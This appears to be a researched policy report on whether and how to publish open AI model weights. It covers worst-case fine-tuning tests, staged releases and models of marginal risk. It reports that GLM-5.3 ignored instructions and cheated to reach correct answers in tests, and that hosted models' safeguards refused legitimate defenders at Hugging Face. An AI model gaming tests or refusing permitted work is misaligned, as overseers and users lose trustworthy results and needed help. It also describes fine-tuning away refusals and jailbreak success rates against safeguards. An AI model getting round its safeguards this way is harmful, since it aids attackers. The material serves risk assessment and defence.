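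Developers can also use the outputs of newer models to train older ones. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. For less than $600, they turned a model that only continued text into one that followed instructions, which they called Alpaca. Connecting a model to a search engine, or to software that lets it carry out long tasks, can add abilities without changing the weights. Better compression and cheaper chips let more people run a model, though they don't make it more capable.

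A small model can absorb only so much, which limits this growth. The earlier total of $600 million over 60 months was based on the assumption that published weights with a serious fault do the same harm every month. The total rises to about $1.14 billion if the monthly harm grows by 2 percent a month as people find new ways to use the weights, and falls to about $350 million if it shrinks by 2 percent a month as users move on.

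A developer has to allow for this uncertainty before release, when its worst-case tests can include only known techniques. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should consider the range of models that others could make from the weights, not only the model it is about to publish. If published weights later prove more capable than the developer thought, it can do little more than warn the people at risk, who then have to protect themselves.

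## How should developers test and stage a release they cannot take back?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should test the most harmful model that others could make from them, and decide in advance which results would make it keep the weights private. It should also widen access in steps, so that people can learn about the model while the developer can still stop the release. Several developers now do some of this, but outsiders can rarely tell what result would have stopped a release.

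### Testing what others could make

The provider of a hosted model can test the whole product customers will use, including its filters, account checks and monitoring. If a model could help someone break into a company's network but its safeguards block almost all such requests, the provider may reasonably release the model, because the safeguards stay in place and the provider can strengthen them later. None of these protections is reliable once the weights are public, so the developer has to test what the model can do without them.

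Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticised earlier open releases for estimating harm from how often the published model refused unsafe requests. Their own tests at OpenAI show that this can be misleading. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the researchers trained it to comply and to make better use of biology sources, it scored above the human experts, who scored about 20 percent.

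### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran this worst-case fine-tuning test before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but could not build a similar one from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they used OpenAI's best training methods, mainly reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

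Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. The researchers also trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a high level of that ability and unlikely to reach it with a little more training.

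The researchers trained the biology version on published and internal question sets while it used a web browser. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, insert errors into procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, with standard hacking tools and a browser that blocked websites containing the solutions.

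The researchers then compared both versions with o3. For biology, they also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| | Biology version | Cybersecurity version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large on several tests | Slight, and within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on practical know-how, worse on the other three internal tests | Equal or worse on every test |
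| Compared with open-weight models | Usually the best, but on most tests another model came close | No comparison |
| Compared with human experts | Still worse at finding mistakes in procedures | No measured comparison |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

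The cybersecurity version failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with hacking. No model in the study, including o3, could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the document that describes the model and its tests, lists two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether attackers could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls High, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second was whether publishing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High, and the company also answered no to the second question.

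The conclusion that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High depends on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below High, because gpt-oss mostly scored below o3. But METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that o3 was already above the expert level in three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in procedures, so much of the reassurance rested on that one ability.

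The comparison with open models probably overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was, because OpenAI did not retrain the other models for harm. Even so, Wallace and colleagues did not think such a comparison was enough, because a series of open releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, can reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out. They advise developers to consider the total risk as well as the marginal risk, which is what a release adds to existing models and tools.

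### What the test could not rule out

The best score a developer gets from a retrained model is a minimum estimate of what others could get. Wallace and colleagues list several ways an attacker might do better. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents used basic tools, although other researchers had got better results by letting a model divide work among several agents. Further training on many biology texts might also have added knowledge that their method could not.

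Attackers can also try more often. If a model succeeds at a task in 3 percent of independent attempts, someone who tries 50 times has a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level hacking puzzles. That many attempts could expose someone attacking a live system, but would matter much less to someone using their own computers to search published code for flaws.

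METR reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. The review was narrow because OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. OpenAI also left out attackers with more resources than the one it had imagined. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for honest purposes and publish the result, which others could misuse.

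METR was also concerned that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High rating. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not reveal them, so outsiders cannot check how close the model came to them. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI approved METR's text after asking for one deletion.

Tests may be better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests cannot show that an AI system is safe. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attackers they have in mind before testing, including their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise, two developers can both report finding no serious danger even though one imagined a lone amateur and the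 other a well-funded team. An attacker's time is especially hard to limit when weights are published, because the file may circulate for years.

### A lower danger threshold for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework of November 2026 is an attempt to turn these concerns into a release procedure. Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the developer assesses | Why open weights differ |
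|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where and under what controls people will use the model | Anyone can use it anywhere, without the developer's controls |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | Which abilities make the harm possible | The developer must count abilities that others could add or restore |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from the harm | Defenders can also use and adapt the model |

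The first three dimensions determine how much danger the release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later if hospitals and companies improve their security.

The answer determines which of three zones the model is in. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after others have altered the model, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access, for example by hosting the model or giving the weights only to approved researchers while it considers a wider release. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If new evidence moves a model into the red zone after its weights are public, the only remaining protection is other parties'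 defences.

Tse and colleagues argue that a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability if its developer plans to publish the weights. Safeguards on a hosted model reduce the risk, and the provider can exclude suspicious users. Published weights are available to every kind of attacker, including unskilled ones who use copies from which others have removed the safeguards.

The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be. A number is hard to set because nobody has reliable figures for how much harm a provider's safeguards prevent or how fast potential harm rises with ability. In a hypothetical case where safeguards prevent 95 percent of the harm a model could do, a hosted model could have 20 times the potential for harm of an open one and cause the same damage. If potential harm doubles with every 5 points on a hacking test, the threshold for releasing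 weights should then be about 22 points lower. If it doubles with every 10 points, the threshold should be about 43 points lower.

Without a numerical threshold, developers must rely on what Tse and colleagues call holistic judgement, and two developers could reach opposite decisions from identical test results. The framework does give some guidance on how much testing to do. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far behind them needs only lighter checks. Developers should also retest after any material change to the model's training or tools.

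Z.AI has a commercial interest in the subject. The framework presents the company's own GLM-5.3 as an example of careful staging, but does not say which zone the model belonged in. The evidence it cites is a post Z.AI published two weeks before releasing the weights, so the post cannot show what the final safety tests found.

### What developers learned by waiting

OpenAI's GPT-2 was an early example of staged release. When the company announced the language model on 14 February 2019, it released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest on 5 November. In the meantime, outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the model's text and how well software could detect it. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Developers can learn from a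 small version how people try to misuse a model, but it may lack the abilities that make the large one dangerous.

Developers now wait much less time. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, eleven days later. This was enough time for an outside test. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities.

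UK AISI and CAISI (2026) had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, which had 41 tasks, it never took full control of the target software, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success there does not mean the model could break into a well-run company.

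The assessment was useful because it came four days before the planned release of the weights, when Moonshot could still have withheld them. CAISI completed the equivalent report on Z.AI's earlier GLM-5.2 too late for that, 22 days after the weights became public. But the institutes could run only some of their tests on the hosted Kimi K3, and they measured the model as Moonshot offered it and did not report retraining it for harm. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so attackers would not have had to remove any refusals, but further training might still have made it better at hacking.

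Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after the model turned out to be better at hacking than planned. The company had trained the model to find security flaws, but the gains were largest at the later stages of an attack, according to Z.AI's model card. During the delay, Z.AI let selected security partners work with the model in controlled environments, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. KrASIA described a "trusted access" programme that at first limited the most sensitive functions to these partners and verified users. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as the reason for such a delay.

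According to the same article, Z.AI added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training comes with the weights.

Z.AI has published little about what it learned during the delay. It described the two weeks as a comprehensive safety evaluation, but the model card includes only standard test scores and no results from the security partners. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the partners found a serious problem or whether Z.AI changed the weights in response. One visible change was to the licence, which had been permissive for GLM-5.2. According to the Chinese news site iFeng, the GLM-5.3 licence requires a security review from companies with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. This requirement covers the largest cloud companies but not small hosting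 firms or criminals.

Z.AI also used its models to help defenders. Around the time of the announcement, baeke.info (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had helped find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Z.AI had made 53 of them public and was keeping the other 2,383 confidential, which gives maintainers time to fix them. Some may already have been fixed. But two weeks is little time to repair more than 2,000 flaws and get users to install the fixes, and once the weights were public, others could use the model to search for the same flaws.

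OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August in *The Defender's Window*, warning that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The post did not name GLM-5.3 but linked to it, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* noted. He did not criticise the two-week delay, and called on companies to use AI to repair their systems quickly. OpenAI competes with Z.AI and sells such tools, so the warning also served its interests.

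*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 failed to take full control in any of the 41 tasks. But in Z.AI's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on the benchmark that contains those tasks, compared with 32.2 for Kimi K3.

Later tests of GLM-5.3 supported the warning about its abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete attacks on software without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, another competitor, but they also cite a CAISI assessment, published on 17 September, that ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

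In October, the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the same research.

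All of this is evidence of what an attacker could do with the model, not of a real attack. It also came after 28 August, too late to affect the release. Z.AI's download page has recorded more than 410,000 downloads in a month and links to 37 compressed versions. The download figure overstates the number of users, since one company may download a model many times, and Cornelißen reports that even the smallest version needs 217 gigabytes. Still, far more people hold the weights than Z.AI could contact.

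Thinking Machines, a US company, published more about its reasons for releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, a worst-case fine-tuning study and early access for four outside organisations. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

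The company concluded that its models were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open ones. It also asked whether harmful abilities would be easier to use because the models handle images and sound or are easy to adapt, rather than treating their lower capability as sufficient grounds for release. This was sensible, since a weaker model can do more harm if many more people can run it. Thinking Machines proposes that developers choose the most open option the evidence supports at each stage, such as monitored hosting or letting customers fine-tune a model that the developer still hosts.

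### One model, two decisions

A hypothetical developer has a new model that is very good at hacking. In a test without safeguards, it completes an attack on a simulated company network in 40 percent of attempts. The developer wants to offer the model as a hosted service and also publish its weights. The limits in the tables below are examples, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

For the hosted service, the main question is whether the safeguards work and whether staff can act when they fail:

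| Step | Evidence required | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the model | Outside experts try to steal the weights and to break out of the test environment | They succeed |
| Test the safeguards | Outside testers spend a month trying to get working attacks from the finished product | Simple techniques work, or more than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds |
| Rehearse a correction | Staff send harmless imitations of an attack through the service | Monitoring misses them, or blocking the account takes more than an hour |
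| Admit approved defenders | Two months of records show how they use the model | Someone misuses it and the provider learns of this only from a victim |
| Open the service to everyone | The earlier tests, repeated with the public version | Any earlier limit is exceeded |

The 40 percent success rate does not stop the hosted release, because ordinary customers should not be able to use that ability. But it does mean the safeguards must meet strict limits, since someone who gets past them could do permanent damage within an hour. Approved defenders may need more of the ability than the public. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced separate levels of access for them in its own service. If the imagined model passes every step, the developer opens the service and keeps the power to withdraw it.

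For the weights, the developer has to assume that every safeguard will fail:

| Step | Evidence required | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the attackers | A written account of their skills, money and time, with the limits for each later step | The developer cannot imitate an attacker it considers likely |
| Retrain for harm | At least 50 attempts by the most dangerous version that the developer and an outside team can make | More than 30 percent of attempts succeed |
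| Compare with open models | The same retraining and tools, applied to the best existing open-weight models | The new model succeeds more than 10 points more often |
| Check the defences | Reports from approved defenders on the flaws they have found and repaired | Serious flaws that the model can exploit remain open in widely used software |
| Review the decision | Someone with the authority to refuse examines all the results | Any result is missing or over its limit |

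With too few attempts, a model that should fail the test can pass by chance. If the developer made only ten attempts and allowed up to three successes, a model that succeeds half the time on average would pass about 17 percent of the time. With 50 attempts and up to 15 allowed successes, it would pass less than 1 percent of the time. The developer also has to guard the retrained copy closely, because that copy is more dangerous than the model it wants to publish.

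Suppose the retrained version completes the attack in 60 percent of attempts, and the best open-weight model does so in 20 percent after the same retraining. The new model fails both limits, so the developer keeps the weights private and continues the hosted service. A good record for that service would not change the decision, because its customers use the model with safeguards. The developer could instead publish a less capable model, or train a new one without the relevant knowledge, though that is hard for hacking.

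The developer should repeat the comparison as other models improve. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put recent open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If a rival's open-weight model reached 55 percent half a year later, the imagined model would pass the comparison but still exceed the 30 percent limit. The developer would then have to ask whether keeping its own weights private still prevented any harm.

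## Does withholding weights help when others can get similar models?

Withholding weights helps only against people who can't get a similar model elsewhere, and only until they can. If capable attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do, withholding can delay defenders more than attackers. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because nobody has measured how long either group takes to find a substitute.

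### The objection

Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason for care in releasing them. Critics reply that this matters only for the abilities a release adds to those already public. If public weights already have the same abilities, nobody can recall those abilities, with or without a second release.

Withholding weights also affects people unequally. A state agency can steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries or train a copy on a hosted model's answers. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software usually can't do these things, or won't break the law to do them. Withholding may delay the agency in getting a similar model by a few weeks and the hospital by a year.

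The earlier two-period example shows when this objection succeeds. Releasing at once was worth 4, and waiting to learn whether the model was dangerous was worth 9. A dangerous model did 80 of damage per period and brought a benefit of 10. If attackers could already do three quarters of that damage with other models, the release would add only 20 of damage per period. Releasing at once would then be worth 16, compared with 9 for waiting, so the developer should release.

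But other models may also provide three quarters of the benefit. Then the release adds a benefit of only 2.5 per period. Publishing at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth 2.25, so waiting is better by the same ratio as before. Substitutes therefore weaken the case for waiting only when they replace more of the harm than of the benefit.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known version of the argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open-weight models create, compared with closed models and existing technologies such as web search. They propose six steps for assessing this risk for each kind of misuse, and work through two examples.

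| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the threat | Attackers range from lone hackers to states | People target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already exist |
| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools and pay for bug reports | Platforms can take images down |
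| Evidence of added risk | No known malicious use of open models | Non-experts can easily make images of a specific person, and there are documented victims |
| New defences | AI can help find flaws and spot attacks | Few, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better tools, and the balance with attackers stays roughly the same | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

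Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from open models was low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, though not necessarily wrong. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk.

The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and depends on an assumption that now looks doubtful. Attackers can now download GLM-5.3, a model that can build complete attacks, which is a large change from what they could download before. Applying the same six questions can lead to a different conclusion as models improve.

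Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, or count what people lose if the developer withholds the model. It also covers only known kinds of misuse, which is a serious gap for a release that nobody can reverse.

### Small increases can add up

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared the build-up of risk over successive releases to water heating too slowly for a frog to notice. It argued that companies or regulators need to decide how much total risk is tolerable before they assess marginal risk.

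Suppose each new open-weight model raises the risk by 10 percent over the one before, and reviewers consider 10 percent acceptable. After twelve releases, the risk is more than three times its original level, although no reviewer approved an increase above 10 percent. If the reviewers had instead capped the risk at double its original level, they would have stopped the eighth release.

A similar problem arises when several developers decide at about the same time. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each publishes because it expects the other two to do so and concludes that its own release will add almost no danger. Together they create a danger that none of them counted. The argument that a release adds little risk is much stronger when comparable weights are already public than when a developer only expects a rival to publish them.

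Publishing weights still adds risk when the only comparable models are hosted ones that their providers control. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, since people also get around their safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on the day of release can't show how much harm the weights may eventually cause.

A limit on total risk doesn't determine what a single developer should do when others ignore it. If rivals keep publishing weights, a developer that holds back gives up the benefits of its own release and may prevent little harm. Cumulative risk is therefore a stronger argument for a limit that all developers share than for restraint by one company.

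### How far behind are open-weight models?

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is a rough guide to how long withholding weights can delay access to similar models. AISI estimates this lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 for the US government found similar results.

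Newer estimates cover later models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the gap in general ability in December by counting the days since proprietary models had reached the same scores as open-weight ones.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Time behind closed models |
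|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

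The estimates use different tests, so the table doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI thinks its figures slightly understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

When progress is fast, a model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In July, AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the big jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. By late August, GLM-5.3 had come close enough to matching it that Fasano and colleagues concluded the spread they had feared had happened.

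Open models can also make attacks cheaper. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but someone could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

These figures don't measure how long a particular attacker or defender has to wait. An attacker might steal a closed model's weights before any comparable open model exists. A small hospital might still be unable to use an open model long after its release because it lacks the computers or staff.

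### Commey's model of who gets delayed

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the objection mathematically, using three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can look for substitutes when a developer restricts access. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and mostly act when a model is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who protect their own systems and the software they maintain.

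The developer has four options. It can keep access controlled, usually by hosting the model. It can give the model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later. It can publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. The model ranks these options by their value to society:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) × [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the yearly benefit of access and H is the yearly harm. The discount rate ρ gives less weight to later years. I is a one-time irreversibility term, equal to the expected losses that arise because nobody can recall the copies, excluding any already counted in H.

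Commey assumes that when weights are withheld, each group has a constant chance per unit of time, λ, of finding a substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ. This rate combines every route, including theft, distillation, independent development and foreign releases. In the baseline, λ is 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait 1.05 and 1.43 years on average.

The value today of a group's future access time is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), where λ is the rate at which the group gains access and ρ is the discount rate. With a discount rate of 0.35, this is 2.09 years for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders, compared with 2.86 for someone who has the model from the start. Restriction gives the adversaries more access than the defenders whenever the adversaries' λ is higher.

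This result does not mean that release is better. After one year of restriction, the adversaries have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute and the defenders have a 50 percent chance. Immediate release would raise both chances to 100 percent, which is a larger increase for the defenders. But opportunistic attackers may have almost no chance of finding a substitute, in which case release would increase their chance the most.

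The result can also reverse if the model is more useful for attack than for defence. Suppose adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (λ is 2 for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders), but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year, release adds about 0.68 units of useful capability to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders.

**When open release wins.** The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less a release adds to what they can do. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, there can be a rate above which open release beats controlled access:

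λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

θ is the net loss from open release if sophisticated adversaries could never get a substitute, as a fraction of all the harm they would do with the model. If θ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.35, λ* is 1.4 per year, so open release is better when the adversaries would need less than about 8.6 months on average to find a substitute. If θ is 1 or more, open release is worse however quickly they would find one, because its other harms exceed its benefits. If θ is zero or less, open release is better even if they could never find one.

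Greater harm from irreversibility raises θ. If it raised θ from 0.8 to 0.9, open release would be the better choice only if adversaries needed less than about 3.8 months to get a similar model. Irreversibility therefore still matters when substitutes exist, because it affects how soon they must become available to justify release.

Commey keeps this irreversible loss fixed as substitutes become easier to find, but it should depend on who has access to the substitute. Much of the loss has already occurred if comparable weights are public, but most of it is still avoidable if one government holds a stolen copy that it keeps secret.

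**The chance of a useful head start.** Giving defenders early access protects them only if they finish installing defences before the adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders finish at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

With μ = 0.5, λ = 4 and a one-year window, it is only about 0.11. Extending the window indefinitely would barely raise it, because the adversaries would still usually be faster. The table applies the formula to this case and to two others with faster defenders and slower adversaries. Its middle row uses Commey's baseline rates.

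| Average time defenders need | Average time adversaries need | Two-week window | Five-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.05 years | 36% | 92% | 93% |
| 4.8 months | 1.05 years | 9% | 55% | 70% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 2% | 9% | 11% |

Fasano and colleagues describe a real head start of about five months. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 became available. But the formula counts only finished protection, and finding a flaw is just the first step toward that.

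Attackers can exploit the delay between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws from the fixes and built a working attack. Defenders who write fixes quickly but deliver them slowly may therefore gain less from a head start than the number of repaired flaws suggests.

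### Why the ranking is uncertain

With Commey's baseline numbers, a defender-first window of 1.72 years is the best option, just ahead of safeguarded open weights. Commey then varied thirteen inputs together, testing 2,048 combinations spread evenly across chosen ranges, and repeated the test with wider ranges.

| Policy | Value to society at baseline | Combinations won, main ranges | Combinations won, wider ranges |
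|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, which were meant to illustrate different mechanisms and were not estimated from data. Controlled access is the best option in 7.7 percent of combinations under a narrower set of ranges and 32.3 percent under the wider one. The 43.6 percent for safeguarded weights is therefore not the probability that publishing them is the right choice.

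Opportunistic misuse and the assumed benefits of openness both affect the result more than the speed at which adversaries find substitutes, on which the objection rests. Controlled access comes out ahead in 25.3 percent of combinations when adversaries' speed is in the slowest quarter of its main range, and in 12.9 percent when it is in the fastest. That share rises from 2.5 percent in the lowest quarter of opportunistic misuse to 38.2 percent in the highest. It falls from 31.5 percent in the lowest quarter of assumed benefits of openness to 6.5 percent in the highest.

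Two of the assumptions probably favour open release. The baseline assumes that safeguards in published weights deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, and the main ranges never go below 30 percent. Both figures may be too high when unskilled attackers can download versions without safeguards.

Every combination also uses the same discount rate, 35 percent a year, so harm five years from now counts for about 17 percent as much as the same harm today. That rate is more suitable for software flaws that defenders will soon repair than for a dangerous ability that stays useful for decades. A lower rate would give more weight to lasting harms but also to the lasting benefits of openness, so its overall effect is unclear.

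### When defenders need the weights

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 intrusion is the clearest example of safeguards delaying a defender. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. Its staff had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the attack data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

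The case supports the claim that safeguards on hosted models can hinder defenders without stopping an attacker who isn't bound by them. The agents that broke in had reduced safeguards. But nobody compared GLM-5.2 with a hosted model that accepted the data, so it is unclear how much the refusals harmed the investigation. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against such safeguards. It advised other organisations to test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

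GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models but was still capable enough for the job. This is a good reason to have some capable open-weight model available, but a weaker reason to publish each more dangerous successor. If existing substitutes reduce the risk that a new release adds, they may also reduce the benefit it adds for defenders.

Organisations might get the same help without a public release. Commey suggests that critical services could keep an approved model on their own computers, or that providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode with fewer refusals. OpenAI took a step in this direction in November 2026, when *GPT-6 Cyber* introduced a hosted security model for trusted defenders. Such a model can avoid unnecessary refusals, but an organisation may still be unable to send it confidential data. Approval also takes time and may exclude small organisations.

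### The risks of provider control

A developer that can withdraw a dangerous model can also cut off people who depend on it. When Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to comply with a government order, its customers lost access regardless of how they were using it. A hospital or security team with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept working.

Besides withdrawing a model suddenly, a provider may read sensitive requests, refuse customers unfairly or censor answers, and governments may pressure it to do so. If many organisations depend on one hosted model, a break-in at the provider could affect them all at once. Commey's baseline sets the one-time loss from such failures to zero. When this loss rises from the lowest to the highest quarter of its main range, the share of combinations in which controlled access does better falls from 25.8 to 12.7 percent.

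To guard against this risk, a June 2026 US presidential memorandum cited by Commey requires agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or substantially changing AI systems used for national security missions. Researchers face a milder version of the problem because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, they can't reproduce an experiment on a hosted model after the provider retires it.

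Open weights make users less dependent on one provider, but many still have to rent computers to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, according to Commey. Someone who rents those chips can switch companies more easily than someone who needs a particular hosted model, though switching may take time in an emergency.

### The case for openness

Advocates of open weights also cite benefits other than security. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models let more people decide how AI should behave, help firms adapt models to private data, and allow outsiders to study them. They also expect a wider variety of models to reduce the chance that one flaw affects everyone. But they note that weights alone don't show how a developer trained a model, and that open models do little to reduce the dominance of the largest chip makers.

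*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, calls for even the most capable models to be open by default. It warns that businesses and public agencies will otherwise have to rent essential technology from a few companies. It argues that governments should restrict a model only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce at lower cost. For example, banks can block fraudulent payments, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen their customers. The commentary also accepts that governments could require outside tests before release and a documented decision.

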